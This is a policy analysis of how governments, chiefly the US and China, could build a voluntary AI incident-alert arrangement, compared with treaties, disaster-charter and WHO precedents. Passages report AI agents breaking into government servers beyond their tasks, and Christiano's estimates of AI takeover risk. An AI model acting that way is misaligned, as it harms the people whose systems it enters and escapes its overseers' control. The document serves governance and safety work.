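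Members need not accept any limits when they join, but they may face some once they activate a response. They may then ask a company to suspend a system, perhaps just after it has shown how capable it is. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. Letting each member refuse a request makes the arrangement acceptable to such officials, but the system causing the harm might then keep running.

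Doing without inspections removes another large obstacle. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. But a government that receives an alert must still decide whether to believe it. Without the operator's records, members would have to rely on outsiders to notice what a government had left out. This sometimes works, as when Hugging Face and the Swarmchasers researchers went public before the operators did, but in Australia it failed for 12 weeks.

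There is good evidence that rivals can reach an agreement without a shared theory of risk. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to four people who attended. The nuclear statement still followed six months later. A shared theory would help more during an incident, when members have to judge how much worse it could get.

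The weakest claim is that the arrangement has few drawbacks. Seth Center, who led the American delegation in Geneva, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese side was courteous but sought geopolitical advantage. He also thinks China may now take the risks more seriously, partly because it has capable models of its own.

Warning a rival also carries risks beyond revealing information about a model and its owner's defences. Every intelligence service learns from an alert about stolen weights that there are weights to look for. An early admission could also become evidence in a lawsuit or criminal case.

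These burdens may not fall equally. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose arms control for AI because they expect China to cheat while American companies obey the law. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles. Their claim about China's intentions is hard to test, but the imbalance could affect even a voluntary arrangement. If American law required companies to report incidents and Chinese companies could keep theirs secret, most alerts would go from the United States to China.

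That would be unattractive if alerts helped only the recipient, but they can also protect the sender. If an American AI agent has entered a Chinese ministry's server, the United States has its own reason to say so before China concludes that it is under attack. Either side could also share less if it got nothing back. Alerts about stolen weights or newly found flaws are harder to justify, because the sender gains less from them. A voluntary arrangement is easier to sign than a treaty, but members will probably use it mainly for incidents where staying silent would endanger them.

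### What the comprehensive proposals demand

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. It would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its main limits concern the amount of computation that goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic):

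- **Above 10²⁴ operations,** the draft prohibits training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that amount.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴,** developers need approval and monitoring.
- **Below 10²²,** they need neither.

Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. The draft also bans research that could lead to superintelligence, since better algorithms would let developers do more with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could after three years match a model trained at the limit with about a twenty-seventh of the computation.

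Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would form the first executive council and decide by consensus. If they agreed to inspect a suspected site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. If sanctions and other pressure failed, members could sabotage or destroy AI hardware, by military force if necessary, and the target would be asked not to retaliate. Members of the voluntary arrangement, by contrast, may decline any request.

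*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a less drastic Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Governments would set a computation threshold, and AI safety institutes would audit every model above it during development. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to make sure development paused. Companies would also undergo audits of their security and management, and cloud providers would report how much computing power their customers use. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and it would need both the United States and China to join.

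Either treaty could have had an effect before the Medicare breach. Under the first, OpenAI might never have trained the experimental model. Under the second, auditors might have found that its safeguards were too weak. With a response arrangement, Australia would only have learned of the breach sooner.

### Whether a response would come too late

The strongest objection from treaty advocates is that some failures leave no time to respond. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain dangerous abilities. Once such a system exists, governments have to control everyone who can run it as well as everyone who can train one. Delay also lets more chips spread to places where inspectors cannot find them. The objection is most serious for loss of control, because even a prompt and accurate alert may be useless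 if people can no longer stop the system.

Paul Christiano made a related case in three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He helped invent a training method that made ChatGPT possible, led safety work at the American government's AI institute and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. He thinks that if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of AI taking over from humans would be roughly 50%, but he stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion.

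Christiano's argument depends on how quickly AI could speed up its own development. As AI takes over AI research, progress could accelerate until developers can no longer control what they are building. They would then need to slow down when doing so was hardest. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he said that powerful systems, or the techniques for building them, would probably leak or be stolen if a company held them back for safety reasons. Governments and companies might also fail to notice the danger in time. He therefore thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and oversight they would need to slow down later.

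He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three on the current path, and the risk of a takeover in that time nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He also thinks the break-in at Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely.

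One reply is that even serious incidents may be recoverable. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares much of Christiano's concern, calls this a central point of disagreement in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). He thinks a break-in by a much more capable model could plausibly grow into a takeover. But the model might also stop once it reached its target score, or people might notice the problem while they could still fix it. In that last case, a few hours' warning could matter a great deal.

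Others doubt the timetable. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that a rapid acceleration will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. Both say that even a 20 per cent chance is enough to justify a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary.

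The timetable is also a problem for treaty advocates. If the danger could arrive within a year, a treaty that takes as long as START did would come too late. Only a very fast deal between leaders, or a decision by the companies, could work on Christiano's schedule. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They propose reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. A response arrangement could be one of those early measures.

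Treaty advocates are right that a response arrangement offers little protection against a fast and irreversible loss of control, and its supporters should not present it as a substitute for prevention. It is still worth having for the kinds of incident that AI agents caused in 2026. It conflicts with prevention only if governments use it as a reason to do nothing else.

### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the London think tank Chatham House, argue that a crisis may make wider agreement possible. In their view, the United States and China put national advantage first, and other countries want access to AI more than they want rules. They think better summits will not change this, but a crisis could, because the harm from doing nothing would become too great to ignore. They recommend writing treaty texts in advance, in separate parts that governments can adopt quickly,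 and giving AI safety institutes a formal role in responding to crises. They draw on the WannaCry cyberattacks of 2017 and on COVID-19.

Their main example of success is the response to the global financial crisis. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, held their first summit two months later. In April 2009 they created the Financial Stability Board to watch for risks across the financial system. By the end of 2010, banking supervisors had published Basel III, rules that made banks hold more capital against losses.

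None of this required a treaty. The board's charter creates no legal obligations, and the Basel rules take effect only when countries write them into their own regulations. The response was fast largely because it built on bodies that already existed. G20 finance ministers had met since 1999, the board replaced a forum of the same age, and the Basel committee dated from 1974. Wilkinson and colleagues also conclude from their cases that responses to crises work best when institutions and expertise are already in place.

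The comparison with AI is weak in one respect, because in 2008 most large economies were losing money at once and needed one another to recover, whereas an AI crisis might hurt one power and leave its rival ahead. The choice of cases is also a limitation, since a study of crises that led to new rules provides little evidence of how often crises lead to none. The paper itself warns that crises have not reliably produced good governance.

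Leicht goes further in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, arguing that experts should largely stop designing preventive agreements and prepare for reactions instead. He gives three reasons. The major powers gain too little from any agreement their rivals could accept. Governments disagree about how important AI is. Their views also change faster than diplomats can negotiate, so a deal about deepfakes or jobs would collapse once ministers began to see AI as a national security issue. The EU's AI Act almost failed in a similar way when AI became a prominent political issue halfway through the negotiations.

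Leicht expects hurried summits on narrow problems, where leaders take whatever workable text is available. He wants experts to have short proposals ready, with parts that work separately. He also warns that such summits can produce terrible agreements. At Versailles in 1919, leaders set aside expert advice because of political demand to punish Germany.

The events of 2026 partly support him. Alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, helped revive talks between the United States and China in the spring, according to the Los Angeles Times. The two governments agreed on a channel after a summer of incidents, none of them catastrophic. Narrow agreements may therefore need less of a shock than either Leicht or Chatham House suggests. There is no such evidence that a comprehensive treaty would also need less of a shock. Harris expects serious negotiations only after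 an incident that kills people, and says the technology to verify China's compliance does not yet exist.

A response arrangement falls between prevention and reaction, because members agree on the procedure beforehand and decide most of the substance only when an incident happens. This avoids much of Leicht's timing problem, since a contact list and an alert form remain useful when ministers change their minds about AI.

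### The UN Emergency Platform

The United Nations has tried to get advance agreement on a general procedure for crises. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a temporary Emergency Platform in 2021 and set out the details in a policy brief in March 2023. In a "complex global shock", one affecting many countries and several parts of life at once, he would convene governments, UN agencies, companies and others for a fixed period, which he could extend if necessary. His examples included pandemics and large-scale disruption in cyberspace, which could include an AI crisis.

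Guterres asked the General Assembly for standing authority to convene the platform, so that the response would start automatically. Some governments worried about their sovereignty and about letting one official decide when a crisis had begun. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, member states accepted that the world needs a more coherent response to such shocks and affirmed the secretary-general's role in bringing countries together. They did not give him the new authority, but asked him to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response within his existing powers and in consultation with them.

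The fixed period was not enough to reassure governments, because they also cared about who could start the process and whether it could commit them without their consent. An arrangement that requires each member to opt in to each activation should meet less resistance, although it will start more slowly than Guterres wanted.

### How long the arrangement should last

A sunset clause of two to three years seems sensible. One year would be too short if the Asia Society is right about how long the two bureaucracies need, and five years would leave members with a list of events written for much weaker models.

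The expiry date also matters. If the arrangement began in early 2027 and lasted two years, it would expire around the inauguration of a new American president in January 2029. A 30-month term would give the new administration about half a year to decide.

Rivals can fail to renew an agreement on time. The United States and China signed an agreement on scientific cooperation in 1979 and usually renewed it every five years. When relations worsened, they extended it by only six months in 2023 and again in 2024, then let it lapse that August. They signed a narrower version in December. The gap of a few months did limited harm to scientific cooperation, but a similar gap in an alert system could coincide with a crisis.

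Three rules would reduce the danger. Each member should renew for itself, so that one refusal does not end the arrangement for everyone. If the arrangement is due to expire during a joint response, it should continue until a set time after the response ends. Members should also have to keep shared information confidential after they leave, or governments will share less as the expiry date approaches.

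It is uncertain whether a stopgap would help bring about a later treaty or displace it. Scholefield and colleagues call incident reporting crucial because it could build support for stronger measures, conceding that the public and politicians may act only after concrete harm. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) also describes voluntary steps as leading to binding rules. But leaders could also point to a working hotline as proof that they had dealt with the problem. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) sets a goal well short of a treaty, which is enough visibility into each other's fears and safety work to prevent reckless acceleration.

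Governments adopted the early notification convention five months after the Chernobyl accident, but they didn't adopt binding rules on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994. Those rules rely on countries reviewing one another's reports and don't include inspections. The convention may have made the later rules easier to agree on, or it may have reduced the pressure to adopt something stronger sooner.

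Members of an AI arrangement could guard against delay by reviewing every alert before each renewal and deciding whether any listed event now needs a binding rule. Any member should be able to call for that review early after a serious incident, since 30 months is a long time on Christiano's forecast.

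## Deciding who joins and who runs it

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, but their agents can cause trouble anywhere. In 2026, these agents turned up in an Australian government portal and on a German wiki. A response arrangement therefore has to connect the governments that can stop a system with those that may notice it first. Each extra member helps make that connection, but also receives sensitive information and may want a say in the response.

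### Four possible memberships

| Members | What they can see | What they can stop | How fast they can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China alone | Incidents that companies in the two countries detect and report | Most frontier systems, including many that their companies run abroad | Within hours if both leaders want to, but either can block |
| Those two, plus states that host AI companies, data centres or chip production | Also suspicious activity in data centres abroad | Also computing power that foreign customers rent there | About a day, with 10 to 15 governments |
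| A coalition without one or both | Attacks on members' networks, and American incidents if the United States joins | Systems in members' own data centres, and traffic into their networks | Within hours among governments that already share intelligence |
| Any government that wants to join | Victims almost everywhere | Whatever the most capable members agree to stop | Alerts at once, joint decisions slowly |

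The speeds are estimates, since nobody has run such an arrangement. Washington and Beijing have begun with the smallest version, which covers the most dangerous misunderstanding. That version would have helped Australia only if American officials had chosen to pass on the news.

Hosting data centres is a stronger reason for membership than making chips, because a data centre's owner can cut off a customer in minutes, while a chip manufacturer cannot stop an AI agent running on chips it has already sold. Choosing members on this basis partly avoids the problem of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but which China would not accept as a member state. Taiwan would still need to receive warnings, and an AI arrangement could copy the satellite rescue system Cospas-Sarsat, in which a Taiwanese telecommunications company takes part instead of Taiwan's government.

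A coalition of allies would be the easiest to start. According to Chatham House, the most feasible first step is rapid-response teams drawn from allied countries' AI safety institutes, because those governments already trust one another and share intelligence. The teams would gain useful practice but could not ask a Chinese official whether an intrusion was an accident.

### What each government gains and fears

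The United States already has a coalition for AI supply chains. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that the United States signed a declaration in San Francisco on 15 November 2026 with Britain, Australia, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, India, Singapore and South Korea. The State Department said that "no nation can secure the foundations of the SI era alone". The signatories promised to protect sensitive technology from "hostile actors" and proposed a working group on AI security and resilience.

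The United States would get early warning from China of AI agents heading for American networks. But it fears giving away its lead, and President Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The United States would probably prefer one channel with China and a separate group of allies, though this is an inference.

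China objected to the San Francisco declaration the next day. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said there should be "no drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings". China would gain warnings and recognition as an equal by taking part, but it probably fears a medium-sized group in which America's allies outnumber it. It may therefore prefer a direct channel with the United States or an arrangement open to everyone.

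The European Union endorsed the September call for governments to share incident reports. It would gain information about developers based outside its territory from joining, but it may fear that companies would present voluntary alerts as a substitute for their duties under the AI Act. The EU would also have to decide whether EU or national officials answer an alert, since the EU and France each have a seat in the network of AI safety institutes.

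Britain coordinates that network and has the best-funded institute, with a budget of about £66 million a year according to Mint's *AI oversight*. A response arrangement would give its experts a larger role, but American companies might share less with Britain if they thought their secrets could reach Beijing. Japan is in a similar position, and may also worry that Washington and Beijing would settle an incident affecting Japan without telling it. These fears are inferences from the two countries' alliances, and neither government has stated them.

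India also signed the San Francisco declaration, but it is not in the institutes' network. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a column in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, complains that the middle powers want a multilateral system and the great powers are offering "a duopoly's switchboard". It also argues that India has an opening because the two powers compete for its market. The column is not government policy, but it fits India's refusal to leave the subject to the US and China. India would probably want to help set the rules as well as receive notifications.

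The Gulf states have a more immediate dilemma. The United Arab Emirates signed both the September call and the San Francisco declaration, and membership would help it show that it hosts data centres responsibly. But on the day of the declaration, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. An Emirati official who reported an incident might therefore reveal a customer that Washington wanted to exclude.

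Countries that use frontier AI without building it would gain the most from warnings and have the least to offer in return. Many are poorly prepared to send warnings themselves. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Countries that don't build frontier AI also depend on foreign suppliers, so they may fear losing access to a model if they report a problem.

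### Help on request: the disaster charter

Space agencies of rival powers already help one another's governments in emergencies. The International Charter "Space and Major Disasters", which dates from 2000, gives countries free satellite images after floods, earthquakes, oil spills and similar disasters. According to the Canadian Space Agency's *A Global Response to Disasters* (2025), the Charter has 17 members, including American, Chinese, Russian and Indian agencies.

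A national disaster authority can register as an authorised user and ask for help directly. A country without an authorised user can go through another country's, a UN body or a regional network in Asia. A 24-hour operator checks the caller's identity and passes the request to an emergency officer, who asks the agencies with the most suitable satellites for images. A project manager then gets the images to the people who need them. Members take turns as emergency officer, and most responses last one to four weeks, according to the Charter's *Guidelines and information for entities applying for Charter Membership* (2016).

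Each agency pays for its own contribution, and no money changes hands. Under the *Text of the Charter* (2000), the bodies that request help promise to use the information only for agreed purposes, to report afterwards on how they used it, and not to sue the agencies. A new member must bring a significant contribution and have the approval of every existing member.

Countries asked for help 11 times in 2001, the Charter's first full year. In 2024 they asked a record 85 times, for disasters in 52 countries, according to the *24th Annual Report of the Charter*. The Canadian agency says that in a year with 63 responses, the first image taken after the disaster arrived within two hours in 90 per cent of cases.

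At first most authorised users came from members' own countries. The members opened registration to every national disaster authority in 2012, and 98 users from 87 countries can now make direct requests, according to the Charter's page on *Universal Access*. Some requests still come through intermediaries, including 22 of the 85 in 2024 that came from the UN's satellite centre.

Russia's space agency joined in 2013 and was still listed as a member in early 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The list does not show how many images it still supplied. Members also exclude disasters caused by armed conflict, and an AI arrangement could similarly exclude military systems.

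The Charter is good evidence that rivals' agencies will help when a victim asks, but much weaker evidence that governments will admit fault. A flooded country loses nothing by asking for pictures, and only six of the requests in 2024 concerned disasters that people had caused, all of them oil spills. Members of an AI arrangement should therefore let victims start the process, so that it does not depend on a government admitting fault.

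### A distress system built by Cold War rivals

Cospas-Sarsat uses satellites to detect emergency beacons on ships and aircraft, then passes their locations to rescuers. Agencies of the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and France signed its first memorandum in Leningrad in November 1979, a month before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. They still ratified it the following year. Levesque (2010), in *Cospas-Sarsat 1979-2009*, explains that the project suited both sides because it had a humanitarian purpose and involved no exchange of money or technology. The Soviet and Western teams kept their own equipment and agreed only to make the two systems work together.

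The first rescue came in September 1982, ten weeks after the Soviet Union launched the system's first satellite. The satellite picked up a signal from a light aircraft that had crashed in British Columbia and relayed it to a ground station in Ottawa, and rescuers saved three people. By mid-1984 the system had helped to save more than 255. The four governments did not formalize the arrangement in a treaty until 1988, after three years of negotiation.

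Under the treaty, Cospas-Sarsat has three kinds of participant. Parties supply satellite equipment, share the common costs equally and make decisions unanimously. Other states can run ground stations that receive the signals. User states need only name a point of contact, keep a register of any beacons they have and accept a few similar duties. All states receive distress data from the satellites free of charge, and participants promise not to sue the parties if something goes wrong.

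*The International COSPAS-SARSAT Programme Agreement* (1988), which the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, keeps up to date, lists four parties, 30 states with ground stations and nine user states. China joined as a user in 1992, began running ground equipment in 1997 and has supplied satellite equipment since 2022. By the end of 2023, COSPAS-SARSAT had helped rescue more than 63,000 people.

Levesque ran the programme's secretariat, so he had reason to present it as a success, but the dates support his account. The most useful lesson for AI is that rivals can agree on the format of a message without sharing the technology behind it. A beacon is an easier case, however, because its owner wants rescuers to find it and officials in Washington did not have to explain why a Soviet ship was sinking.

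### AI companies as contributors

Companies often hold the decisive evidence about an incident, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach, and can usually suspend a system faster than any ministry. Some writers would therefore give them a formal role. Bayer (*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, 2025) suggests a global organisation in which major companies are members alongside states, with a crisis response mechanism for misaligned AI. Governments would keep a veto over basic ethical standards. She argues that engineers from rival countries often agree on technical standards when their governments cannot, and that open membership would be better than private lobbying.

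That argument works better for standards than for emergencies. A company with a vote on activation would be deciding whether to suspend its own product or a competitor's. Chinese officials would also be unlikely to send evidence about a Chinese model to a group that included OpenAI and Google.

The disaster charter offers a better model, in which private satellite operators supply some of the images without being members. AI companies could likewise name a contact who is available at all hours, send logs on request and advise on how to stop a system, without voting or seeing other companies' evidence. Each company would normally deal with its own government. These terms don't settle whether the law requires a company to report, which matters more than its title in the arrangement.

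### Who could host it

A host would keep the contact list up to date, relay messages and organise meetings. The most obvious candidate is the network of AI safety institutes, which has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and the Gulf states are not members.

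Chatham House thinks the network is probably the best future home for rapid-response teams, because its members already test models together and some have agreements with developers. But its work is research. When it met in Seoul in July 2026, it had just completed guidance on how to evaluate models, which is very different work from answering emergency calls at any hour. To host these teams, its members would have to change its mandate and persuade China to join, or at least to connect a Chinese institution to it.

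The American member is also in a weak position. Now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that politics will shape the center's findings. This link to the White House could speed up decisions during an international response, but it would give other members more reason to doubt the center's technical judgements.

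The center receives $10 million a year according to that report, or $15 million according to Lee and Hedlin (2026) in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. Both figures are far below the British institute's budget. Lee and Hedlin add that China has no equivalent central body.

Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) proposes building a rapid response network on these institutes. It would include Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, India, Canada and China. Members would be bound to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from AI crossed a border. Governments would also sign notification agreements that set a minimum response every signatory could manage under its own laws. According to the article, these agreements could be reached within months, without a new treaty body.

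The proposal responds to an incident involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In December 2025, Grok began producing thousands of sexualised images of real people an hour, including images of children. Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot, Britain opened an investigation and French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, the social network that carries it. The company then blocked such images only where they were illegal. The article argues that this was an easy case, since images of child sexual abuse are not protected speech anywhere, and that governments still failed to act together.

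Including China is the proposal's main strength. Its 48-hour deadline would be a clear improvement on the Australian government's nine days in the Medicare case. But the 48 hours would start only when an institute learned of an incident, and that is too long if attackers can exploit a newly discovered flaw in ten hours. The binding commitments are also a problem, because a safety institute cannot usually bind its government, and American officials would resist a legal duty to act on other countries' complaints about content. Data sharing could start as a voluntary commitment, with a shorter deadline for a first notice.

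A UN office would be more acceptable to China and to countries outside the American alliances. Chatham House suggests that the UN's office for digital technology could write procedures for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for a treaty. But it also says that the UN lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI, and that the United States has withdrawn from several international bodies. The UN might do better at asking for help on behalf of countries that have no direct link, as its satellite centre does for the disaster charter.

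A neutral state could host a small secretariat. Singapore has an institute and good relations with both powers, but Beijing may object to its having signed the San Francisco declaration. Switzerland did not sign and has long experience as a host. The host may not need to be strictly neutral. Cospas-Sarsat has had its secretariat in Montreal since 2005, and Russia remains a party even though Canada is a party and an American ally. Legal status mattered more to the programme than the host's neutrality. The secretariat had previously worked in London under a contract with a satellite organisation, and when that organisation was privatised in 1999, the programme found that it had no legal standing of its own.

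Members could also take turns leading. The disaster charter's lead agency changes about every six months, which spreads the work and keeps any one country from taking over. A similar rota for AI might put China in charge during an incident at an American company. Members could accept that if the lead only called meetings and had no right to see the evidence or hold back an alert.

Having no host would be cheapest, and it works for two countries. But 20 governments form 190 pairs, and someone has to check that the phone numbers still work. A reasonable start would be direct contact between the United States and China, a small secretariat in a third country for everyone else, and technical help from the institutes when members ask.

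### Including the countries most exposed

The Tribune's column argues well against a small club. A private channel may prevent a miscalculation between Washington and Beijing, but it excludes everyone else. A country with few security specialists may be the last to notice an AI agent in its hospitals and the least able to remove it. It would also have had no say in which incidents count.

Four states run Cospas-Sarsat and 17 agencies run the disaster charter, yet both satellite systems serve countries around the world. Governments can likewise let everyone send and receive AI alerts while only those able to act decide on a joint response. This adds little delay, because an alert needs no vote. The complaint about power partly remains, because the states that own the satellites still write the rules. The charter also took 12 years to let every country make requests directly, which would be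 far too long for AI.

An AI arrangement could begin with three tiers, as in this illustration:

| Tier | Who might join | What they contribute | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responders | Governments that can get a frontier developer or large data centre to suspend a system, such as the United States, China, the EU and the United Arab Emirates | An official who can act at any hour, and a share of the secretariat's costs | Alerts, technical evidence and a choice about joining each response |
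| Investigators | Governments with experts who can analyse an incident, such as Japan and India | Specialists on call | Alerts, and evidence from the cases they work on |
| Alert members | Any government | A point of contact that passes a test call, and a promise of confidentiality | Immediate alerts about incidents that affect them, general warnings and the right to ask for help |

A government's tier would depend on what it can contribute, and it could move up as China did in Cospas-Sarsat. No existing member could veto a new alert member, because otherwise Washington and Beijing would keep out each other's friends. General warnings should go out only after the victims have fixed the flaw, since earlier warnings would help attackers exploit it. Alert members should also have some say in the rules by electing a few representatives to each review of the list of covered incidents.

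Suppose a Chinese company runs an agent in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and the agent starts copying files from a Kenyan government health server. Kenyan staff can see only an Emirati IP address. Kenya, an alert member, reports the copying to the secretariat, whose duty officer calls the Emirati point of contact. Emirati officials have the data centre suspend the company's access and tell China which company was running the agent. Chinese officials then ask the company what task the agent had. The United States receives a general warning later, unless the agent was using an American model.

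If only the United States and China belonged, Kenya would have nobody to call. The wider membership has a weakness too, because the Emirati officials might not want to admit that a Chinese company was using American chips. The United States could promise not to use alerts to enforce its export controls, but it probably would not make that promise. The officials could still cut off the company and tell Kenya that they had done so without naming it. That would protect the server, but Kenya would not learn whether the intrusion had been an accident.

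## Setting the conditions for an alert and for activation

A government that notices an incident has to decide whether to send an alert and whether to ask for activation. An alert should need much less evidence than activation, because it takes up only an hour or two of a few duty officers' time and the sender can correct it the next day. After activation, members may ask a company to suspend a system that hospitals and banks rely on, and nobody can undo the disruption if the alarm was false.

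The evidence also arrives in that order. On the first day, officials may know only that an agent entered a server from a foreign address, and it can take weeks to learn what it was doing there. A forum post on crisis planning, *the first 72 hours after a frontier ai incident*, sets a suitably low bar for first contact by recommending that governments open a technical channel once a foreign link seems plausible, before anyone assigns blame in public.

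*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, as of 17 November 2026, the United States and China had not said publicly what would justify even an alert, or what either side should do after one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described a direct channel for each government to tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models. His description leaves unclear whether a victim could use the channel first, although the victims of the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins both went public before OpenAI did.

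### The rules for reporting disease outbreaks

For almost 20 years, health officials have treated raising an alert and activating a response as separate decisions. Under the International Health Regulations, which member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2005, a government first reports a worrying outbreak, and the WHO then decides whether it is an international emergency. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most mature international system for reporting incidents.

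Annex 2 of the regulations gives national officials four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event. Smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild poliovirus and new subtypes of human influenza require notification whatever the answers. The government must notify the WHO even if officials have not confirmed the cause.

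Most of this applies to AI with little change. The question about travel and trade could become "Might another government mistake this for an attack?" An intrusion like the Medicare breach would then warrant an alert even if it did little harm, because it is unusual and a rival could easily misread it.

The WHO's director-general declares an emergency after consulting the government concerned and a committee of outside experts. The government can object but has no veto, and the committee only advises. In July 2022 the director-general declared mpox an emergency although the committee had split nine to six against it.

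Governments have often reported outbreaks late. SARS was spreading in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report it to the WHO until February 2003. That delay was one reason for the 2005 International Health Regulations. Even so, the WHO learned of the first cluster of COVID-19 cases on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission, not from a formal notification. It declared an emergency on 30 January, a week after its emergency committee had first met and failed to agree.

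The 24 hours begin only when a government has assessed the event, so a reluctant government can postpone the deadline by delaying its assessment. In an AI arrangement, the 24 hours should begin when any official receives the first report. Under that rule, Australia's agencies would have had to explain why they took nine days to pass the news between them.

Governments also have reason to stay silent. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain, the European Union and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. A government would hesitate to issue an alert about an AI incident if it expected its AI companies to lose foreign customers as a result.

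The United States has moved away from this system. President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the WHO in January 2025, and this took effect a year later. In July 2025 his administration, citing national sovereignty, also rejected amendments to the regulations that had added a higher "pandemic emergency" level. States outside the WHO can take part in the regulations, so it is unclear whether the older text still applies to the United States. An administration that objects to a WHO official's powers over disease is unlikely to let an international official declare an AI emergency.

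### Eight criteria for AI incidents

Gomez and most of her co-authors belong to Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, a research programme. They drew on the health regulations and on rules for finance, aviation and nuclear safety to write a flowchart for AI incidents. It has three outcomes: escalate, which is close to activation; alert; and discard. Officials would go through eight criteria in order:

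1. Was AI a cause? If it clearly was not, they discard the incident. If the evidence is unclear, they keep the case open while they look for more.
2. Is the system in an excluded field, such as defence? The framework itself proposes no exclusions.
3. Has a model given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone copied the weights of a dangerous model, with no confirmation that the copy is contained? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can correct or shut down a system? Any yes means escalation, even if nobody has come to harm.
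4. Does the incident share a root cause with recent ones? If so, officials assess the combined harm. They look back about 30 days for a shared technical cause, 60 for a similar use of AI and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and is it severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale)? If so, they escalate.
6. Do other countries need to help contain the incident? Confirmed harm in two or more countries means escalation. So does harm that is spreading across borders, if it is irreversible or if stopping it requires action abroad. Other spread across borders leads to an alert.
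7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others? If so, they escalate.
8. Was this a near miss that could have been severe, caused by a fault that other systems may share? If so, they send an alert. Otherwise they discard the incident.

The third criterion works like the list of diseases that governments must always report. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that in such cases there is little time to intervene and nobody can see the whole path from the event to the harm.

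Officials would estimate the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1, with separate estimates for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state and repairing the effects on society. They can judge within hours whether the process has stopped, but may need years to judge the effects on society. Until they know more, they would use the worst estimate consistent with the first reports. This follows an argument from environmental economics that when damage may be permanent and its extent is uncertain, it is worth giving something up to keep options open. For AI, the argument favours early activation when copies of a model may be spreading.

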